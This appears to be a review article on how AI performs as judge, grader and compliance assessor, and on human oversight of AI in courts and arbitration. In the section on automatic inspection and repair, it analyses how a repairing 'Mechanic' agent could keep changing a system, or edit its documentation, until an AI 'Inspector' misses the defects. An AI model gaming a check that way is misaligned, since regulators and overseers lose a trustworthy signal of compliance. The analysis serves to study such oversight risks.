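*JusticeAxis* treats the court's decision as correct, so it cannot show whether an AI system improves on a judge. Some of the cases may also have been in the models' training data, since the recordings were public and a well-known crime is recognizable even with the names changed. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 94% of the cases, but no human judges took the same test, so nobody knows how often a second judge, given the same file, would have agreed with the first.

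## Tests of legal skill, persuadability and compliance assessment

A judge should be open to good arguments, but not so open that the side with the better lawyer usually wins. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, whose first version appeared in April 2026, measures how AI judges balance these two demands.

### How far better advocacy moves an AI judge

The study uses 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges disagreed in every one, so no answer is plainly right. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, acted as judges. Each model judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. Because the researchers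 assigned the sides at random, each advocate should win half the time if advocacy makes no difference.

The study defines persuadability for any pair of advocates as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each won and n is the number of trials. A score of 0 means the two won equally often, 0.25 means one won 75% of the time, and 0.5 means one always won.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average across all pairs, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The large commercial models were steadier judges than some of the others, but the stronger advocate in that pair still won 66% to 79% of the time when they judged.

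Suppose such a judge decides 100 evenly balanced disputes between householders and builders, and every builder can afford the stronger advocate. If the builders win 75 instead of the 50 expected with equal advocates, 25 householders lose cases they would otherwise have won. Human judges presumably respond to good advocacy too, since people pay more for better lawyers. The study did not test human judges, so it cannot show that AI judges are worse in this respect. The advantage might also be cheaper to remove in an AI court, which could offer both parties the same model to draft their arguments.

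Some of this influence is legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a legal point that the judge would have missed. To test this, the researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. When a model argued against a copy of itself that lacked the summary, the informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but the margin was usually small and only one result was statistically significant. Legal substance therefore has some effect, but the study does not show how much of the remaining effect is due to style. Two law graduates who compared the arguments both preferred GPT-5.1, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their preferences are a weak standard.

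An AI judge that resists persuasion may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable set-up, yet it changed its decision in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. A coin toss would change the decision in about 50% of cases.

Among the large commercial models, swapping the order changed 11% to 18% of decisions. Part of this is ordinary randomness. One set-up of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time when it received no arguments. A model with that consistency could give a different answer in up to 15% of repeat runs, which is more than the 11% that changed. Randomness does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because one of its set-ups gave its most common answer 97% of the time, yet swapping the order changed 18% of its decisions. A court could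 guard against this by running every case in both orders and sending it to a person if the results differ.

The researchers also tested one-sided arguments. Each judge first decided a case without any arguments, then saw GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 7% to 11% of cases, while the open model Qwen3-32B did so in 93% in one set-up. In one set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it was given the argument afresh, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. An AI court that showed its draft judgment to the losing party and invited comments could have the same problem, unless it also let the winning party respond.

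Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. Within the commercial model families, the larger model was usually harder to persuade than the smaller one.

### The Polish qualifying exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber (also translated as the National Board of Appeal) decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. They take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The pass mark for the judgment is 50 out of 100. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three 2025 models on that year's exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a small Polish model. The models had one attempt and the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search legislation and past rulings.

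In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 answered 74% correctly and Bielik 70%. Claude hit a usage limit and submitted only 30 of the 50 answers, 20 of them correct. All three models failed the written judgment. In separate tests on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate at extracting the facts that decide formal questions, such as whether an appeal arrived on time and with the right fee.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to mark the scripts, giving it the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

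| Script | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave every script zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave every script 28. Between them, the models that wrote the scripts had cited articles that did not exist or did not apply, and GPT-4.1 had discussed a legal problem that the facts did not raise. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's total marks would not correct them. A deduction of 50 would bring GPT-4.1 close to the examiners' figure, but Claude would still be ahead of GPT-4.1, and Bielik would have 35 instead of 8.

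The examiners admitted the scripts looked like professional judgments at first glance. An expert panel like the one in Volokh's test caught the errors only when it read closely.

The exam had a single case, and the models are now well out of date. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on German law exams and got much better results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of 581 published exam cases, GPT-5.4 passed 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76%. The models may have seen some of those cases in training, but GPT-5.4 also passed all 15 unpublished cases, which were somewhat easier.

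Those marks also came from an AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini. This time the researchers compared it with human graders, who marked 45 answers blind, and its marks correlated fairly closely with theirs (0.76). The grader was newer than GPT-4o, and its marking scheme follows the fixed steps of a German legal opinion, which may leave less room for marking on general impression.

The two sets of results do not show how much models improved in a year, because the German cases are written for students and the Polish exam selects adjudicators. Human examiners are not a fixed standard either. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 people graded the same 15 German exam answers. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale, on which 4 is a pass.

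### When AI graders agree with one another

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, August 2026) gives a reason for caution about replacing such variable human marks with agreement among several AI graders. The study uses recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. In such cases the court asks whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, and whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society.

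GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case, wrote its own reasoning and predicted whether the court would find a violation. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's in 22 cases and scored from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the model had covered each step. Three other 2026 models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) did the same.

The AI graders agreed moderately with one another, with an α of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The graders' agreement did not make them valid substitutes for the students, because graders that agree can share the same errors.

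The students are a weak standard, however, because their own α was only 0.09. Raina and colleagues explain that nearly all of the students' scores were at the top of the scale. The students were within a point of one another 87% of the time, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement because they gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. This narrow range also makes it hard for even a good grader to correlate strongly with them. The study is therefore good evidence that agreement among AI graders does not prove them right, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong.

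The students and the AI graders did agree on which of three sets of instructions had produced the best reasoning. AI graders may therefore be useful for comparing two systems on average but too unreliable to determine whether a particular judgment is sound, which is what a litigant needs to know.

With the instructions that produced its best reasoning, GPT-5.4 predicted the outcome correctly in 77% of cases. A program that always predicted a violation would have done equally well, because the court had found a violation in 77% of them. Across all the scored answers, the quality of the reasoning was almost uncorrelated with whether the prediction was right (r = 0.08).

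One case, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted the restriction, partly because prison staff could not reasonably search large amounts of loose paper for outside messages. GPT-5.4 missed this point. It also wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful, but moved on to the next step without concluding that it was. The court had the advantage of knowing from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed the legal basis. Even so, a judge who thinks an interference is unlawful has to find a violation on that ground.

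### Whether a technical file meets the AI Act

Compliance files might suit AI better than human rights cases, because the assessor compares a document with a list of requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on this task for the EU's AI Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation of real AI systems, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 extracts of documentation for fictional systems. All the systems are high-risk under the Act, with uses such as credit scoring, hiring and exam supervision.

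The model first wrote an overview of each system. It then planned whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act, and wrote an extract that followed the plan. The articles cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. In a third of the plans, the system was meant to comply. The breaches in early versions were far too obvious, so the researchers revised their instructions with help from legal experts.

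Three people with legal training, some of them still students, read each extract and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to comply. Their agreement was moderate (α = 0.651). They disagreed most about a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5.

Ten models then rated the same extracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median rating, with a weighted kappa of 0.863 (1 is again perfect agreement), and was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 extracts. GPT-5 scored 0.849, and o3 mini scored lowest at 0.624. These figures do not show that Gemini is more reliable than a lawyer, because kappa and α are different measures and taking the median of three ratings reduces the effect of any one expert's unusual ratings.

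The weaker models usually erred by being too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated an extract more favourably than the experts did in 54% of cases and less favourably in under 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the experts. The two best models tended to be slightly stricter than the experts.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may well do better. The test's main limit is that it treats the file as true, and a higher score would not change that. A model that read only Discourse's own description would not have found the two missed access reviews. Marino and colleagues point out that developers could also tailor their documentation to get a better assessment from an AI.

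A newer test covers knowledge of the AI Act instead of files. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a challenge that the German company regenold ran that year. The challenge has 110 questions, each with a list of points a correct answer must contain. Two off-the-shelf set-ups of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, covered every point on 85% to 89% of the questions. Five developers entered assistants built for such work, but only two beat GPT-5.5 overall, mainly by being more concise and citing the Act more precisely.

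Some of the errors are matters of taste, such as answering "not necessarily" where the experts wanted a plain no. Others could get a company into trouble. One question concerned a contractor that adapts an AI system and runs it under its own brand, and most answers left out part of the contractor's duties. Another answer said that a provider who discovers a risk must correct the system only if the system breaks the rules, but the expected answer was that the provider must investigate and correct it immediately.

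GPT-5.4 graded these answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 verdicts in a sample. The contrast with the Polish exam is probably due largely to the format. An expert had already decided which points mattered, so GPT-5.4 only had to check whether an answer contained a particular point. A reviewer who checks a verdict may also be more likely to agree with it than one who marks the answer independently.

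The benchmark applies the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment, so some of the model answers may be out of date.

### Automatic inspection and repair

Marino and Lane (2026), who also worked on AIReg-Bench, argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that human assessors will be unable to keep up with changes in AI systems. A system may contain dozens of models, and developers may update it continually, so it will probably have changed by the time an assessor has finished. Marino and Lane also cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost. They conclude that compliance will have to be "computational", with software that monitors a system throughout its life and keeps it within the law.

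In their design, an "Inspector" examines the system and reports which component breaches which provision. A "Mechanic" then tries to fix the breach, for example by removing errors from a dataset, retraining a model or amending the documentation. These steps repeat until the Inspector finds the system compliant. Ideally the corrected system goes straight into use, because waiting for a person to test it would slow the process.

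Marino and Lane consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful because the Mechanic then leaves the defect in place. Such findings were o3 mini's most common error. To avoid them, the Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information about the system. Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to it is an open research problem.

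The loop adds another risk. Because the Mechanic stops only when the Inspector finds nothing wrong, it may keep changing the system until the Inspector misses its defects. If the Inspector wrongly passes 5% of defective versions and its errors are independent, ten failed repairs have a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass. A Mechanic that can edit the documentation might also change the documentation instead of fixing the system.

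Such software would be closer to certification than to ordinary compliance work if customers or regulators relied on the Inspector's finding. Marino and Lane mention that an independent auditor or a regulator could operate the Inspector. That auditor would also need a test outside the loop, such as an unannounced check of the system in use, because the Mechanic would already have adjusted the system to pass the Inspector's test.

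## Studies of people who check or use AI output

Many rules on automated decisions, audits and judging rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills and official documents, including the GDPR, that call for such a person when governments use algorithms. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do what these documents expect of them.

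### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system decides benefit claims under a clear rule, so that every decision is either right or wrong, and an official checks each one before it takes effect. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the official corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the official wrongly changes. Review lowers the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

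If the system decides 1,000 claims with an error rate (*e*) of 2%, it makes 20 errors. An official who corrects 25% of them (*c*) fixes five and leaves 15. If the official also wrongly changes 1% (*f*) of the 980 correct decisions, that adds about 10 errors, so the total rises from 20 to about 25. The official rarely changes a correct decision, but errors still increase because there are 49 times as many correct decisions as errors.

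Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when *e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is 3.8% here. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the same official would reduce the errors from 100 to about 84. If an agency buys more accurate software and keeps the same reviewers, review could therefore go from removing errors to adding them without the agency noticing. With a system that errs 2% of the time, the official would have to catch 49% of its errors, instead of 25%, to avoid adding to the total.

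The formula counts all errors equally, although some are much worse than others. In the example, if each error by the system did five times as much harm as each one by the official, review would reduce total harm by about 15%, even though it would increase the number of errors.

It also ignores that review can lower *e* itself. A supplier may test its software more carefully if it knows that officials will examine the output, and a claimant may be less willing to lie. An official who sees the same mistake in several files can have the software corrected for everyone.

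The values of *c* and *f* can also vary. Officials may do better if they concentrate on unusual claims than if they skim everything, and they may stop looking for mistakes if they almost never see one. If the law sets an open standard, people may disagree about which decisions are errors.

### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

Few studies report enough to apply this test to real legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It examines lawsuits in Los Angeles by companies that buy unpaid consumer debts. Only 6% of people sued over debts there respond, so court staff have to notice any defect in the claim. They spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen legal requirements to check.

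The researchers first audited 188 cases that the court had decided in the debt buyer's favour without AI. In 4% of them the court should have refused judgment altogether, for example because the debt was too old. In 10% it should have awarded less, and in 32% it should have made the company correct its papers first. Human review can therefore be a weak standard to compare AI against.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. It recommends an answer for each of seven requirements and links to the passage or table in the case file that supports the answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Students were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points on average and 26% faster when they used the assistant.

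| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
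| Company requests no more than it first claimed | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six requirements, students who checked the AI's recommendations were slightly more accurate than the AI alone, though the study did not show that the difference was statistically significant. On the seventh, review made the results worse. The published figures imply that in 204 reviews the AI alone made 14 errors on this requirement, while students using it made 19.

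Results for the same requirement show why it matters how serious errors are. Students working alone made 20 errors, and students with the assistant made 19. Seven of the 20 let a company collect more than it had claimed, compared with one of the 19. Nearly all the assisted students' errors were rejections of valid requests. A company can probably correct a wrongful rejection by asking again, but a debtor who never came to court may lose wages to pay money that nobody could lawfully demand.

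The students showed some automation bias, accepting some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. Worledge and colleagues designed the links to make checking easy, and confirming a date on a highlighted page takes much less time than searching a 55-page file for it. A reviewer who had to decide whether a builder took reasonable care could not check the answer by clicking a link.

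The form of the help also mattered in an earlier experiment with 206 law students. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) found that AI highlighting in a legal complaint cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. One-sentence AI summaries brought no benefit.

The students in Los Angeles had ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as court staff, and worked for one evening. Staff who used the assistant every day for a year might come to trust it too much, or learn where it tends to fail. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court.

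### Judges who overrule the software

Judges have much longer experience with risk scores, such as the COMPAS score in the Wisconsin sentencing case. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern AI. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores and conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. Judges often overrule the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time.

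In the first randomized trial in a real court, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some bail cases but not in others. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing people did not differ significantly between the two sets of cases.

A judge who resists automation bias may still be a poor reviewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which a minority of judges made better bail decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant details that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. When judges in Virginia departed from the scores, they were more lenient to young defendants and harsher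 to Black ones. In the formula, frequent overruling can raise *f* as well as *c*.

Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen ran an experiment that supports the same point. People who saw a risk score predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone.

A language model can influence a judge in ways a score cannot, because it gives reasons as well as a recommendation. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that a single chatbot answer can become an anchor, a starting point from which the judge does not move far enough. They would rather show judges several answers side by side so that disagreements are visible.

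They also cite a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then asked a language model to write the justification. The text always supported what the judge already believed, so its errors were easy to overlook. The judges trusted their own decision more than the machine, so this is not quite automation bias. A rule requiring judges to decide before they consult AI would therefore not ensure that they read the reasons critically.

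### Green's critique and the replies to it

Green reads the research as showing that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them. He argues that these policies also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a bad algorithm, assign someone to approve its output and present the arrangement as safe. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person, who becomes a "moral crumple zone".

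He proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages, and does not conclude that governments should let the software decide alone or never use it. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to be able to examine the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the system.

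Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's evidence that judges often overrule risk scores is a partial reply to Green. It weakens the worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends, more than it weakens his conclusion. Green claims that people oversee algorithms badly, and a judge who overrules the wrong recommendations is also overseeing them badly.

The Los Angeles experiment is a better counterexample, because most of the students' checks improved slightly on the AI's answers. It also fits Green's proposal, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. He wrote before language models could cite the page that supports each answer, so reviewers may now be able to do things that the older research suggested they could not.

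Green's claim that oversight policies legitimize bad systems is harder to test. Without a rule requiring human review, a government might abandon a doubtful system, as he would hope, or keep it and drop the reviewer, as Britain's Social Security Act already allows for benefit claims. Even weak review might be better than none if it sometimes catches a serious error.

Green's remedy is also difficult in practice because suppliers update their models often, and evidence about how well officials review one version may not apply to the next. Repeating a full public approval each time would be slow. A simpler requirement would be to occasionally insert known errors into reviewers' work and publish how many they catch and how many correct outputs they change.

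### The field experiment in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with judges who use generative AI. It took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. The researchers worked with the national judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes and links its answers to the passages it finds.

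The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on how to use it and check its answers. A second group of 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

Access alone had a modest effect. After 40 weeks, judges in the second group had logged in about 20 times on average and sent fewer than 50 requests. Judges with the targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 requests.

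Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received the tool and targeted training in spring 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no such judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average district. They estimate that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved about $38.50 that the courts would otherwise have needed to spend on more judges, or at least $10 on cautious assumptions.

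The estimate is surprisingly large for a tool that the trained judges opened once or twice a week. If they accounted for all the extra cases, each resolved nearly a third more than before. Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that these judges worked longer hours. Part of the increase may have another cause, since the figures cover only one year after the training began. The figures also don't show how much of the effect came from the tool rather than the lectures, because the judges trained in 2024 received both.

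Appeals fell by less than 1% for each 20-point rise in the share of trained judges, but this result did not hold under the strictest statistical checks. The extra cases therefore probably did not noticeably increase appeals. But appeal rates are a rough measure of quality. A litigant may appeal against a sound judgment out of anger, or accept a bad one because an appeal costs too much or nobody has noticed the mistake. It would be more informative to know whether higher courts reverse more of these judgments, but that may take years to find out.

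The researchers also had a GPT model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It picked the later ruling as better in 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the group without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers together agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence of better writing, though AI graders can overrate polished legal text, as GPT-4o did when it marked the Polish exam scripts.

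Records show that nearly 60% of the judges' requests to JudgeGPT asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. Another fifth asked for something closer to judging, such as assessing which decision was right or writing an order with little guidance. The targeted training encouraged judges to use JudgeGPT for editing and summaries and to ask it fewer open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented answers.

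The experiment tested AI as an aid to judges rather than a replacement for them, because a judge remained responsible for every case in all three groups. It also provides less evidence about human review than its size suggests. Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges to verify the references that JudgeGPT gives, but the study did not measure how often the tool was wrong or how many of its errors the judges caught. The results support giving trained judges a tool of this kind where courts are badly understaffed, at least when the judges volunteer, as these did.

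### False citations that reviewers missed

Court filings provide evidence of how people check AI output outside experiments. Lawyers must check what they file, and whether a cited case exists is one of the easiest things to check. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill AI, a legal data company, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

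Most of the American entries involve people without a lawyer, who may not have known that chatbots invent cases. Lawyers account for 587 of the entries. Vaquill AI counted 14 such entries for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its output properly. The rise could come from wider use of AI even if lawyers are checking more carefully. The database also misses many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that courts overlook some false citations and do not mention others in their decisions, and that most state trial court decisions never reach the legal databases.

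In April 2026 the problem occurred at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms. Its emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist, as Legal Cheek (2026) reports. The firm had AI policies and compulsory training, but its lawyers did not follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm's standard review before filing also did not catch the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

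The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. It had a strong reason to check each citation, because any mistake would help its client. In most of the Los Angeles debt cases, the defendant never responds, so nobody does this check for the court.

A check that catches errors can also falsely reassure people that the corrected version is sound. In a Louisiana injury case, a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined the lawyer $1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

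Larger penalties have not stopped the increase, though there might have been more cases without them. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In the same article, Charlotin attributes the increase to AI being "too good — but not perfect", which fits Lord Sales's warning about automation bias.

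Judges have missed false material too. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and other errors. The institute blames automation bias, but the same errors would occur if nobody had read the draft. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case over false citations, and Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on them. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it was based on authorities that did not exist.

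## AI in working courts, arbitration and agencies

Most AI systems courts and arbitration bodies now use either help a person with part of a case or draft a decision for a person to sign. Some government offices issue decisions that nobody has considered individually, but they usually do so with much simpler software than a language model.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

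In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private arbitrator, rather than a court, decide their dispute. Courts normally enforce the award without reviewing whether it was right, so a mistake in an award is harder to correct than one in a court judgment. If software drafts the award, the arbitrator's check of the draft therefore matters a lot.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, opened its AI arbitrator to users in November 2025. Both parties must agree to use it. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers administration and a human arbitrator's fee, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* The respondent has ten business days to answer. The claimant's full submission, the respondent's response and the claimant's reply then follow at ten-day intervals. The software summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and each party corrects the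 summaries of its own material.

The software also lists the people and companies involved, so that the association can avoid appointing an arbitrator with a conflict of interest. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains that the parties may object to the arbitrator the association appoints. The software then summarizes the whole case, including a timeline and the key issues. The parties comment on this summary, and the arbitrator reads it with their comments.

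After that, the arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can respond with feedback. The software then drafts an award that cites the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the award. The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

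The parties are well placed to catch factual errors, since a builder whose invoice the software has misread will probably notice and has good reason to object. But the builder cannot challenge a legal analysis that only the arbitrator sees. According to Mondaq's article, the association has published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator must review that analysis. If $1,500 of the fee went to an arbitrator who charged $500 an hour, it would pay for three hours to read the file, test the analysis and correct the draft.

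At launch, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator handled only two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association considers it "not suitable" at present for cases with live witnesses or complex facts (Dechert, *Arbitration*, 2026), so it does not have to decide which of two witnesses to believe.

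The association trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Law360 (2025) reports about 1,400 cases, while the National Law Review article reports more than 1,500 awards. Courts rarely review the merits of awards, so the awards show how experienced arbitrators decided but not whether they were right. Law360 adds that few other fields have such a uniform set of past decisions, which could make the system hard to extend. The association's next target is payment disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025).

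### Savings forecasts and missing results

LawNext also reports that Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive in 2025, forecast that the system would cut the cost of a case by 30% to 50% and its length by 25% to 30%. By December 2025 the association expected minimum savings of about 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* gives similar minimums, but McKinsey helped build the system.

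Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a projection that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That reduction of 40% to 50% is about twice the advertised figure. It is also hard to reconcile with the timetable, because the answer and the three submissions can take about six weeks. That leaves almost no time for drafting and review unless the parties file early or the association starts counting the days later.

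These are all forecasts by the association or its partner, and they could not be tested at first. The system had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must consent. A party that expects to lose has little reason to agree to a quicker award.

The association now describes savings of 20% to 25% in time and at least 35% in cost as "early results". It forecast the same figures before the system had issued any awards, and it does not say on its page how many cases they come from or what it compared them with. The May 2026 National Law Review article attributes similar figures to "early testing". It is therefore unclear whether the system has issued an award since March.

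The American Arbitration Association has introduced a simulator that gives one party a non-binding prediction before it files a claim. The association's president, McCormack, was due to step down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that the legal AI company Clio has chosen McCormack as its general manager of judiciary.

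The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. They would learn more from this information if the association also tested arbitrators with drafts that contain known errors.

ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, describes a larger role for its software. It says that its aiADR system makes findings of fact and law and "reaches a decision", and that a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound before the company releases the award. An arbitrator who would have decided differently might let the draft stand because its reasoning is sound, much as an appeal court defers to a reasonable tribunal. The AAA insists that its human arbitrator decides every case, but in practice arbitrators at the two organizations may do nearly the same work.

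The difference could matter if the losing party goes to court. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has already set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. It also asks how anyone would detect such overreliance without obvious signs such as invented cases.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Michigan

Some courts use drafting software without the parties' consent. About half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County are testing Learned Hand, a program that condenses hundreds of pages of motions and drafts rulings in the style of the judge's earlier writing. The pilot mainly covers motions such as requests to decide a case without a trial or approve a class-action settlement. It costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

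The software drafts tentative rulings, which California judges often publish before a hearing so that the parties know what to argue about. Judges in the pilot must review and edit the draft before adopting it. The company says its software checks every sentence against the sources and links to them. This makes an invented case easy to catch, but it does not help a judge notice an argument the draft has left out.

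Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts that AI could save time on repetitive tasks but calls using it to generate rulings "problematic". He argues that a draft "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a law clerk wrote it. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot made the same objection anonymously. The court replies that clerks and research attorneys have long drafted for judges without replacing their judgment.

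Hochman thinks human drafts have the same effect on judges, which weakens his case against AI in particular. But a flaw in the software could affect every judge who uses it. Judges could limit a draft's influence by writing down a provisional view before they open it, if they have time to read the motions first.

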